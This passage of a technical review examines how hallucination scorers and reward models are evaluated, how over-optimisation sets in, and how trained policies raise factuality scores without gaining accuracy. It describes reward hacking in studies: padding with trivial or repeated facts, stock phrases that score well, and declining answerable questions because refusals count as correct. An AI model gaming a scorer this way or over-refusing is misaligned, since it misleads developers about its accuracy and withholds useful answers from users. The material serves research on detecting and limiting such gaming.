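The answers came from nine widely used models. For some answers, the researchers added a hidden instruction to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o labelled each answer as accurate or inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of sets on which the two models disagreed, and people only spot-checked the result.

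This filtering probably makes the test easier than real use. It removes any set with an error subtle enough that the two models disagreed about it, and it counts an answer as accurate if neither model detected an error. More than half of the sets also use deliberately induced errors, which reward models detected more easily than natural ones.

| Scorer | Factuality | Average over all six parts |
|---|---|---|
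| LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter judge | 87.2% | 82.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model | 84.6% | 84.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 as judge | 82.7% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 75.5% | 79.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge | 73.3% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 67.4% | 77.7% |

The best scorer of 2025 therefore ranked an inaccurate answer first about one time in eight. Newer large judges may do better, but recent judges aren't always reliable. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports factuality scores of 45.3% and 43.9% for two small judges that write their own grading criteria.

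Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score is surprisingly low, given that its own choices helped make the answer key. It picked the most accurate answer for the key, but in the test Malik and colleagues had each judge either pick the best answer or rate every answer from 1 to 10, and reported whichever method worked better. Claude may have valued other qualities in a "best" answer, or lost points by giving several answers the same rating. A developer who wants a factuality score should probably tell the judge to consider only accuracy.

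Human labels have limits too. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He et al., 2026) cites agreement of only about 63% between raters on Anthropic-HH, a public collection of human choices between chatbot answers. If raters err independently and equally often, each picks the better answer about 75% of the time, so even a perfect scorer would match a single rater's choices only about 75% of the time.

Many tests of hallucination detectors avoid human labelling by comparing each answer with a stored reference answer. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) points out that this measures agreement with the reference, not correctness. It finds that the resulting errors are strongly skewed towards false positives, where correct answers are labelled as hallucinations. If a developer tuned a verifier to such labels and then used it to train a policy, the policy would learn to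 avoid true statements that the reference omits. The reference can also be wrong. Bang and colleagues found incorrect reference answers in TruthfulQA, a popular set of questions. They also report that the set has leaked into models' training data, so a scorer may have memorised it.

Labelling faithfulness to a document involves borderline cases, such as the true but unsupported job title that Roit and colleagues' summariser added. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) ranks seven categories from contradiction to explicit support, including one for claims that depend on outside knowledge and another for ambiguous claims.

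The paper scores detectors in two ways. The first drops the unsure cases and the sentences without facts, merges the other categories into "faithful" and "unfaithful", and measures how often the detector is right. The second measures whether the detector's scores rank sentences correctly, which is closer to how best-of-n and GRPO use scores. Dropping the unsure cases probably makes a detector look more reliable than it would be in training, where the policy will write many borderline sentences and the scorer has to score them all.

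### False passes and false alarms

A verifier makes a false pass when it accepts a false claim, and a false alarm when it flags a true one. High overall accuracy can hide a high rate of either error. If 10% of claims are false, a verifier that accepts everything is 90% accurate but catches none of the false claims. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* therefore uses balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on faithful and unfaithful text, so a verifier that accepts everything would score 50%.

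Even a verifier that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of claim raises a lot of false alarms. Suppose it checks 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. It flags 90 of the false claims and also 90 of the 900 true ones, so half of its 180 flags are wrong. The proportion depends heavily on how accurate the policy already is:

| False claims among 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are wrong |
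|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 270 | 70 | 21% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 84% |

As the policy improves, a growing share of the penalties falls on true claims. How much harm this does depends on the reward. If the reward is the share of accepted claims, it averages 0.1 + 0.8 × the share of true claims. The verifier's errors add noise and shrink the average difference in reward between answers by a fifth, but a more accurate answer still scores higher on average. This no longer holds if the false alarms cluster on one kind of true claim, such as obscure facts. False alarms also matter more when the update penalises individual sentences, as Li and Ng's does, because each one then makes a particular true sentence less likely.

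An all-or-nothing reward, given only when every claim passes, is much more fragile. If the verifier accepts each true claim independently with probability 0.9, a completely accurate answer with 2 claims passes 0.9² = 81% of the time, but one with 20 claims passes only 0.9²⁰ = 12% of the time. Verifier noise alone would therefore train the policy to write short answers.

The noise also nearly erases the difference between good and bad answers. If the verifier accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, a two-claim answer with one false claim passes 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1), while a flawless 20-claim biography passes only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). For the biography to pass 81% of the time, the verifier would have to accept about 99% of true claims.

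Factual precision doesn't favour short answers on average, since both accurate answers have an expected score of 0.9. But best-of-n keeps only the highest-scoring answer, so it can still favour the short one, which gets a perfect score 81% of the time.

Real mistakes are not independent. When a person is obscure, the search probably fails for many claims at once. Long answers about famous people would then pass more than 12% of the time, and those about obscure people almost never would.

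Measuring these rates takes more labels than measuring overall accuracy. In a sample of 1,000 claims with 100 false ones, a measured detection rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 points. Breaking the results down by topic would leave only a few false claims in each group.

### Calibration

A developer can check the calibration of a verifier or probe that outputs a probability by grouping claims with similar scores and comparing those scores with the share of claims that are supported. For a reward model, the Bradley–Terry formula converts the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that raters will prefer the first. If a gap corresponds to 77%, raters should choose the first answer in about 77% of pairs with that gap.

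Malik and colleagues included a test of whether score gaps make sense, using questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should also be larger than the spread among the right ones. If "red" scores far above "green", training will push the policy towards "red" without improving accuracy. For biographies, the equivalent fault would be a large score gap between two accurate versions and only a small one between an accurate version and an invented one.

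Malik and colleagues found that a judge rating four answers from 1 to 10 tends to give several of them the same rating. In GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same rating.

A single score also doesn't show how uncertain the judgement is. Wang and colleagues' reward model instead draws many scores for each answer, which form more separate clusters when human raters disagree more. Using the spread to reject uncertain judgements improved the model's decisions. But the spread reflects disagreement between people, so if every rater overlooks an invented date, the scores may be tightly grouped and wrong.

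### Topic, length and style

Developers who choose a reward model by its average score can end up with one that is worse at detecting hallucinations. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same starting model, Tülu 3 8B SFT, on two collections of preferences. The best model trained on the Skywork collection had a higher overall average than the best one trained on the Tülu collection (66.7% against 63.5%), largely because it was much better at recognising on-topic answers. But it scored about 11 points lower on factuality, which measures hallucination detection (62.9% against 74.3%).

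*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) measures how much style interferes with a reward model's ability to detect errors. For the chat part, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, then inserted a factual error when prompted, and human annotators confirmed both versions. Each version appears in three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting), which gives nine pairings of a correct and an incorrect answer. In the easy pairings the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in the normal ones the styles match, and in the hard ones the incorrect answer is more elaborate.

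| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

When style favoured the wrong answer, Skywork's model scored slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. SOLAR has the best hard score of the three but does better on hard pairs than on easy ones, which suggests that it prefers short, plain answers. A developer who looked only at the hard scores might wrongly conclude that style doesn't bias SOLAR.

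RM-Bench's overall percentages combine chat with code, maths and safety. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which uses RM-Bench to study bias in reward models, lists only 129 chat prompts out of 1,327, so the test of inserted factual errors is a small part of the total. The overall scores haven't clearly changed much since 2024. Skywork's model had the top score then, 70.1%, and the stronger reward models that Malik and colleagues trained a year later, all with about 8 billion parameters, scored between 66% and 71%.

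A reward model can give a true sentence and a false one nearly the same score. The reward model URM gave 4.48 to a one-sentence explanation that correctly said Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence. GRPO can magnify such small gaps because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If the three sentences formed one group, their advantages would be roughly −0.6, −0.8 and +1.4, so the update would strongly reinforce the longer error and make the correct sentence less likely.

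A separate score labelled "correctness" doesn't necessarily solve this. Nemotron-340B-Reward gives one, along with a verbosity score. When Liu, Yao and colleagues plotted the two scores, correct and incorrect answers separated clearly only in the safety part, where one answer refuses and the other complies. In maths and code, the correctness scores overlapped heavily.

### Results on the policy's own answers

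Scorers are usually tested on answers from many models, but in training they rate answers from only one. Malik and colleagues tested whether their benchmark predicts how well a scorer works in that setting, starting with best-of-n. They used Tülu 3 8B SFT to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven sets of tasks, including maths, code and short factual questions, then selected the answers that each of 113 reward models scored highest. Benchmark scores correlated with task results at 0.87, and factuality was the best predictor of the benchmark's six parts.

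Reinforcement learning was much less predictable. The researchers trained the same policy by PPO with 17 of the reward models and averaged its results on nine tasks. The policy averaged 54.1 before this training.

| Reward model used for PPO | Benchmark score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu-based, highest score | 68.7 | 59.8 |
| Tülu-based, moderate score | 49.8 | 60.2 |
| Tülu-based, trained on reversed preferences | 6.1 | 38.0 |
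| Llama 3.1 Instruct-based, highest score of all | 72.9 | 54.5 |

The benchmark identified terrible reward models but could not rank the decent ones. The highest-scoring reward model was almost useless for training, apparently because it came from a different line of models than the policy. Reward models trained on different prompts from those used in PPO also did worse. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other benchmarks. They don't establish why a shared origin matters so much, although a separate experiment found that reward models gave slightly higher scores to text from the model they were built on.

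These results also make the reward models look better than ordinary training would. For each one, the researchers reported the best checkpoint (saved version of the policy) from any stage of training, so the table wouldn't show if the policy later got worse. The nine-task average is also a poor measure of hallucination in long answers.

Liu, Yao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and PPO results, compared with 0.21 for the older RewardBench. They describe their benchmark as strongly correlated with policy performance, but the 0.55 figure comes from only four reward models and has a p-value of 0.07.

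A public benchmark is therefore a reasonable way to shortlist scorers. To choose among them, a developer needs labels on answers that the policy itself has written, preferably with the prompts, length and sampling settings that training will use.

### Planted failures

Ordinary answers may contain few of the tricks that a model could discover in training, so developers can deliberately write answers that use them. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for FActScore. They wrote five biographies made of trivial facts and five that repeated or paraphrased easy facts, then used these as examples to generate many more. Two models, Mistral 7B and the much older and weaker GPT-2, learned to imitate each style.

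| Answers | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary biographies | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 scored far higher by writing trivial facts like "he is a person" than Mistral did with real biographies. Repetition didn't work for GPT-2, probably because a model has to know at least one fact about someone before it can repeat it. Checking facts against the web with SAFE didn't solve the problem. On the same biographies, trivial facts raised Mistral's SAFE score from 61.7% to 84.8%. The increase on medical questions was tiny, from 83.4% to 83.6%, but only because ordinary answers already scored so well. SAFE still rated trivial answers to those questions as highly as useful ones.

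Core, the filter that Jiang and colleagues propose, selects claims before the verifier checks them. It drops claims that don't follow from the sentence they came from, and never keeps two claims when one implies the other. It also weights each claim by how surprising it is, given a list of trivial facts about any subject:

weight = −log(probability of the claim, given the trivial fact that makes it most likely).

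With natural logarithms, a claim with a probability of 95% has a weight of 0.05, and one with a probability of 1% has a weight of 4.6. Core keeps the compatible set of claims with the largest total weight and discards claims that the trivial facts already imply.

In a harsher test, Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported claims false, and padded them with trivial or repeated sentences. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies got a higher FActScore than the clean originals, but they never scored higher when Core was used. The researchers had no human labels for these texts, so the test can show that the score moves in the right direction but not that its value is accurate. They also warn that other tricks may still work.

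Core isn't designed to stop a model from combining true claims into a false story. For example, a biography could combine the birthplace and education of one scientist with the discoveries and prizes of another who has the same name. A search may support each claim, and the claims are specific and don't repeat each other, but the person described doesn't exist. A developer can test for this failure by splicing together the biographies of two people who share a name, or by putting real events in the wrong order. A verifier that judges claims one by one will probably accept most of the result. To catch the error, it must also check that all the claims concern the same person and that the events are in the right order.

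Another useful test is to run the scorer on answers from models trained with competing methods. Amatya and colleagues applied the rewards from several factuality methods to one another's answers and found that some gave higher scores for length, format or brevity. The reward from one method, FLAME, ranked the untrained model's answers above those of the model trained with FLAME.

### Why high average accuracy is not enough

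A benchmark measures average accuracy on a fixed set of answers, while training keeps producing new answers and reinforces those that score well. A fault too rare to affect the benchmark average can therefore come to dominate what the policy writes. Suppose one in 1,000 of the policy's answers contains a trick that the scorer overrates. A test on 475 answers has a 62% chance of containing no example, and a single example would lower measured accuracy by only 0.2 points. One pass through Chen and colleagues' prompts produces 16,000 answers. About 16 would use the trick, which is enough for the update to start reinforcing it.

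A scorer's error rates can change quickly during training, as Roit and colleagues' results show. Before reinforcement learning, their classifier accepted 63.9% of summaries, while raters found 27.3% faithful. Even if the classifier accepted every faithful summary, the remaining 36.6% it accepted were unfaithful. Since 72.7% of all summaries were unfaithful, it accepted at least half of the unfaithful ones. After training with the weaker KL term, it accepted 94.7% of summaries and raters found 56.6% faithful, so it accepted at least about 88% of the unfaithful ones. These estimates are rough, because they assume both percentages describe the same summaries, and the raters were strict.

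The classifier hadn't changed, but training had mainly removed the errors it could detect, so by the end its approval was weak evidence that a summary was free of errors. Only new labels collected during training would have revealed this.

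## How far to optimise against an imperfect scorer

Over-optimisation begins when the score keeps rising but quality stops improving. How soon this happens depends on the kind of errors the scorer makes, the data used to build it, and how far training has moved the policy from the original model.

### Why a high score overstates quality

An answer picked for its high score usually owes part of that score to a lucky error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out how much of a high score is real. If quality and error are independent, both follow a bell curve and the errors average zero, then

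expected gain in quality = gain in score × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error).

If the scorer's error has the same variance as the answers' true quality, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. If the error has three times the variance, the answer is on average half a point better. Errors like these waste some of the optimisation but don't make answers worse. In reinforcement learning, errors that change at random each time the scorer runs also tend to cancel out over many updates, because they don't favour any particular kind of answer.

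Reward errors do more damage when they correlate with a feature of the text that the policy can learn to produce. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were usually better in the reward model's training data, it may keep scoring longer answers higher after the extra length stops helping. Factuality rewards can have the same fault. Amatya and colleagues found that one such reward rose with the number of filler claims, which are true but don't help answer the question. More updates don't average out these errors, because every update pushes the policy in the same direction.

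Gao and colleagues think such errors are the main reason quality eventually falls. Random error with a less regular distribution could also cause the fall, for example if a scorer is usually accurate but occasionally overrates an answer enormously.

### Summaries that people stopped preferring

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports this decline with human raters. The OpenAI team trained GPT-3-style models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They collected 64,832 human comparisons of summaries, fitted reward models to them, and trained policies by PPO with a KL penalty. They also trained the raters closely, and the raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

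Moderate optimisation worked well. Raters preferred an optimised 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to those written by the posts' authors 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the authors' summaries. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduced the gains from this kind of training and confirmed that they grow with model size.

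Raters also marked summaries from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Accuracy meant faithfulness to the post, and a summary with even a small unsupported detail could score at most 5 for it. The reward-trained models scored higher than the imitation-trained ones on all four scales, with the largest gain in coverage. Coherence had little room to improve because every model already scored highly. The best model, with 6.7 billion parameters, got full marks for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for its imitation-trained counterpart. Its summaries were also longer, which explains about a third of its lead in the comparisons with the posters' own summaries.

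To see how far optimisation would keep improving summaries, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier reward model, with different KL penalties. Raters again compared the results with human-written reference summaries. They liked the summaries more after light optimisation but less after stronger optimisation, although the reward model predicted that they would like them more. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

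The most heavily optimised policy whose summaries Stiennon and colleagues published had a KL divergence of 250 nats from the starting model, compared with 14 and 18 for their two final models. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.) Its summary of a post about taking up gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Stiennon and colleagues note that such summaries still convey the rough gist, but four of the published examples mention an attempted compromise that doesn't appear in the summaries the posters wrote themselves. Some of the posts may have described one, but the policy was probably repeating a stock phrase that scored well, and such a phrase can easily be a faithfulness hallucination.

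These summaries also tend to end with a plea for help. The researchers found a related fault in a later reward model of the same size, 1.3 billion parameters. They added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and aren't asking for advice. The reward model scored the altered summary higher about 66% of the time. A larger 6.7-billion-parameter model did so only about 25% of the time.

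As the policy improves, the differences between its outputs get smaller and harder to detect, even for a reward model that hasn't been over-optimised. The larger reward model agreed with raters on 70% of pairs from the imitation-trained policy but on only 62% of pairs from the reward-trained one. Agreement between raters also fell, from 71% to 60%, so the reward-trained policy's summaries were probably just harder to rank.

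### Measuring the peak

Human ratings are too expensive to collect at dozens of points along many training runs. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores, which they called the "gold" reward, as the true reward. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those labels and kept the rest for testing. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

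They expressed the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original. With natural logarithms, the curves that best fitted the true reward were

best-of-n: true reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β log d).

The coefficient α describes the initial improvement, and β describes how strongly further optimisation offsets it. Both depend on the optimisation method and the proxy.

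Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and the true reward there is α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper mistakenly gives the peak's position, α/(2β), as the maximum reward.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and the true reward there is βd.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on the number of samples:

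KL = log n − (n − 1) ÷ n.

With the invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| Samples (n) | KL in nats | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Sampling 16 answers gives 90% of the best possible result, so stopping too early loses little here. Generating 10,000 answers would take more compute and give a worse result.

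The peak's position is sensitive to β. If β were 0.30 instead of 0.25, the best n would fall from 148 to about 43. In the reinforcement learning formula, the same change would move the peak from about 400 nats to about 106. A developer would therefore need precise estimates of both coefficients to choose a stopping point in advance. Given good estimates, the formula can work well. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

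Larger proxies and more data improved the true reward and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were little better than guessing. Training a proxy four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not improve it, but training it once on 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially.

Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and so gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. However, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a later study of methods such as DPO in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one.

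Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n did for a similar improvement, so a KL limit that works for one method would be wrong for the other. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers compared them at the same proxy score.

One example from the paper shows the limits of the gold model. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers according to a small proxy was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about tornadoes, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the correct answer's. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't capture differences between the gold labels and what people want. Since human raters often miss hallucinations, a reward model fitted to their choices probably misses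 many too. Accuracy could therefore start to fall before the gold score peaks.

### How much optimisation the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no equally neat rule for how the coefficients change with the amount of data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a rule for how the best true reward a policy can reach depends on the number of comparisons used to train the scorer, M, and the KL divergence the developer allows, K.

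In their mathematical model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others. If only a fraction p of answers suits a new prompt, the data can at best identify the highest-quality answer among about 2pM. The best of m draws from a bell curve is typically about σ√(2 log m) above average, so the gain from better data grows very slowly. The KL limit separately restricts the gain to σ√(2K). Together these give

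maximum gain = σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)).

Suppose p is 1%. With 10,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is 5.3, so a KL divergence above 5.3 nats cannot raise the maximum gain. With 100,000 comparisons, the limit is 7.6 nats. Optimistically, then, ten times as much data supports about 2.3 more nats and raises the maximum gain from 3.3σ to 3.9σ. In best-of-n, 2.3 more nats corresponds to sampling about ten times as many answers. The gain that Aouad and colleagues can guarantee has the square root of M inside the logarithm instead of M, so ten times as much data would support only about 1.2 more nats, or about three times as many answers.

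Nobody knows p for a real scorer, so the formula shows how the KL limit should grow with the data but not what the limit is. It also gives only a maximum and doesn't describe the decline beyond it, because the proof assumes an ideal scorer that estimates quality as well as the data allow. Optimising against that scorer never makes the expected result worse. A real reward model can be much less accurate on unfamiliar answers.

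To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. With noiseless labels, a curve based on √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak reward. When they added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the curve explained about 95% to 96%.

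The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but a curve based on plain log M fitted almost as well as the proposed formula, and slightly better in the noisy tests with the smallest proxy. The diminishing benefit of each additional comparison is therefore better supported than the exact formula.

Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also had more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the benefit attributed to more comparisons may therefore come from more varied prompts. The published fits describe the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so the advice on setting a KL limit rests mainly on the theory. Instead of using reinforcement learning, Aouad and colleagues reweighted existing answers to imitate its ideal result. They list human preferences and actual policy training as future work.

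### Deciding when to stop

Neither Gao and colleagues nor Aouad and colleagues fitted their curves to a hallucination scorer, which may behave differently. Factual precision, for example, cannot rise above 1, whereas a reward model's score has no fixed maximum. A developer who trains on a verifier's score should expect that over-optimisation is possible but will have to measure where it begins.

A developer can decide when to stop training by holding out a better scorer that never contributes to the reward. This could be a panel of careful human checkers, or a slower verifier that reads whole web pages instead of short search extracts. The developer saves a copy of the policy at regular intervals, has each copy answer the same set of prompts, and plots both scores. Early in training, both should rise. The held-out score will usually rise more slowly, because part of the gain in the proxy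 reward is error, so a widening gap alone is no reason to stop. The time to stop is when the held-out score levels off or falls while the proxy reward still rises. The developer can then go back to the saved copy with the highest held-out score. This procedure follows naturally from Gao and colleagues' curves, though they didn't test it.

The two scorers need to make different mistakes. If they use the same claim extractor and search engine, both may give high scores to the same misleading answers, so their scores would rise together while accuracy falls.

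The developer should also plot hallucination separately from overall quality. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a study of medical reasoning, a policy trained only on outcomes improved from 3.42 to 3.65 on a combined score. Its correctness, relevance and consistency rose, but its factual support fell by 0.43. Quality can also fall while factuality improves. When Chen and colleagues rewarded factual precision alone, it rose by 24.7 percentage points, but the trained model's answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's.

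These checks need enough answers to detect a real change. If factual precision varies between answers with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an average over 200 answers has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a drop of 1 point between two copies could easily be chance. At Min and colleagues' estimate of $4 per biography, checking 200 answers from each of ten copies by hand would cost $8,000. Picking the best copy is also a mild form of best-of-n. If all ten were equally accurate, the one with the highest measured precision could appear about 2 points better than it is, so the final accuracy figure should come from new prompts.

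A KL penalty can limit over-optimisation too, but it may be no better than stopping early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but produced no measurable gain in true reward. Its main effect was to make the policy settle at a smaller divergence. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. A strong penalty can also stop a policy from reaching its highest true reward. This may have happened to Roit and colleagues' summariser, which was more faithful under the weaker of their two KL terms, although the two versions also differed in other ways.

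Once the scorer's reward and the true reward diverge, the developer can also improve the scorer and continue optimising. Combining several reward models may help, as may refitting the reward model to new labels on the policy's latest answers. Gao and colleagues estimate that spreading the same total distance d over k rounds of refitting would add β × d × log k to the true reward. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues didn't test. However, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports diminishing gains from repeated refitting.

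Stiennon and colleagues refitted their reward model in this way several times. The final version's training data included more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from policies trained against the previous version. These comparisons covered the kind of summary that the previous version was most likely to overrate.

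## How models raise the hallucination score without becoming more accurate

A model trained against hallucination can raise its score by making fewer false claims, as intended. It can also raise it by making fewer claims of any kind, declining to answer, adding true but unhelpful claims, or replacing precise claims with vague ones. None of these requires new knowledge, and each changes the answers in a way developers can measure.

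### Saying less

The pressure to say less is strongest under an all-or-nothing reward. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small reasoning models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, with a reward of this kind. For long answers it was

reward = factual score − 0.2 × format penalty − 0.2 × density penalty.

The factual score is 1 if a judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, finds support for every claim, and 0 otherwise. The format penalty applies to garbled or repetitive text. The density penalty, meant to discourage thin answers, is 0 for a comprehensive answer, 0.5 for one with some additional information, and 1 for one that only answers the question.

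That penalty is probably too small. Suppose each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing. An answer with 5 claims then passes 77% of the time, and one with 20 claims passes 36%. Even after losing the full 0.2 for thinness, the short answer averages 0.57, while the long one averages 0.36.

The table shows both models before and after the researchers' preferred version of training, in which the judge checked a summary of the policy's reasoning. The tests are questions about a supplied document, FActScore biographies, and LongFact questions, which call for answers of several paragraphs. The last column is the product of the two middle columns.

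| Model and test | Answers counted as fully correct | Correct claims | Claims per answer | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo, document | 35.0% → 79.4% | 85.2% → 94.0% | 14.2 → 5.4 | 12.1 → 5.1 |
| MiMo, biographies | 1.0% → 10.0% | 19.1% → 27.2% | 19.7 → 11.3 | 3.8 → 3.1 |
| MiMo, LongFact | 32.0% → 51.5% | 84.7% → 91.2% | 23.3 → 15.9 | 19.7 → 14.5 |
| Qwen3, document | 47.1% → 79.4% | 83.6% → 93.1% | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 |
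| Qwen3, biographies | 5.0% → 44.2% | 28.7% → 75.7% | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| Qwen3, LongFact | 38.0% → 73.0% | 89.9% → 97.3% | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 |

Claims per answer fell in every row. On the document questions, MiMo's answers lost about seven correct claims each and fewer than two wrong ones. Only Qwen3's biographies gained correct claims, and their wrong claims fell from about twelve per answer to two. Some of the improvement is therefore real, at least on this sample of 100 biographies.

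The first results column needs more caution because Wang and colleagues counted a refusal with no claims as a correct answer. When they read the biographies themselves, they found that the trained Qwen3 models refused about 30% of requests and MiMo about 20%. Refusals could account for about 30 of Qwen3's 44.2 points. Another version of MiMo, trained without a check on its reasoning, reached 21.2%. If it also refused 20% of requests, only about 1% of its answers were error-free biographies, which is no better than before training.

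Refusals seem to have received a high reward in training too. Under its instructions, the judge passes an answer if every sentence is either supported or needs no support, and "I don't know" needs no support. A refusal would therefore receive at least 0.8 under the published formula. To average a higher reward, a comprehensive biography would have to pass more than 80% of the time. If it made 20 claims, each would need about a 98.9% chance of passing.

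The researchers tried two other ways to keep answers informative. In the first, a judge, which was told to ignore accuracy, compared each answer with the original model's and gave a bonus to the more informative one. The number of claims barely rose. The researchers suspect that the judge kept choosing the shorter answers because the original ones contained so many hallucinations, which would mean it considered accuracy despite its instructions.

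The second bonus was the number of claims in the answer divided by the number in the original model's answer. It produced longer answers, but with the lowest accuracy of the three approaches on all three tests. That isn't surprising, because the ratio counts false claims as well as true ones. The target was also inflated, since Qwen3's original biographies averaged 16.6 claims, of which about 12 were wrong. A policy that stated only what it had reliably learned would fall far short. Counting only supported claims would fix both problems but would reward filler, and Wang and colleagues don't report trying it.

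They did try replacing the all-or-nothing score with the share of supported claims. Claim accuracy improved slightly, with little benefit for whole answers.

A developer can detect this problem by plotting the number of supported claims per answer alongside precision. If precision rises while the number of supported claims falls, the model is leaving out correct information. Word counts are less reliable because an answer can lose half its facts and stay the same length.

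### Declining to answer

Abstention is useful when the policy would otherwise have guessed wrong, and a fault when it could have given the right answer. Which of these training encourages depends on three rewards, for a right answer (r), an abstention (a) and a wrong answer (w). If the policy has a probability p of being right, answering earns p × r + (1 − p) × w on average. That is more than abstaining earns when

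p > (a − w) ÷ (r − w).

For short questions, Wang and colleagues gave 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering has the higher expected reward when confidence is above 10%. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gave 2, 1 and −1 for the same outcomes, which puts the threshold at 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. A policy that is 40% sure of a date should state it under the first reward and decline under the second.

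The threshold drops to zero when wrong answers and abstentions both score 0, as they do in most tests of language models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that abstaining is then never the best response, however unsure the model is. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A 1 in 365 chance of being right is far too low to justify stating a date, but under this scoring a random guess still has a higher expected score than abstaining.

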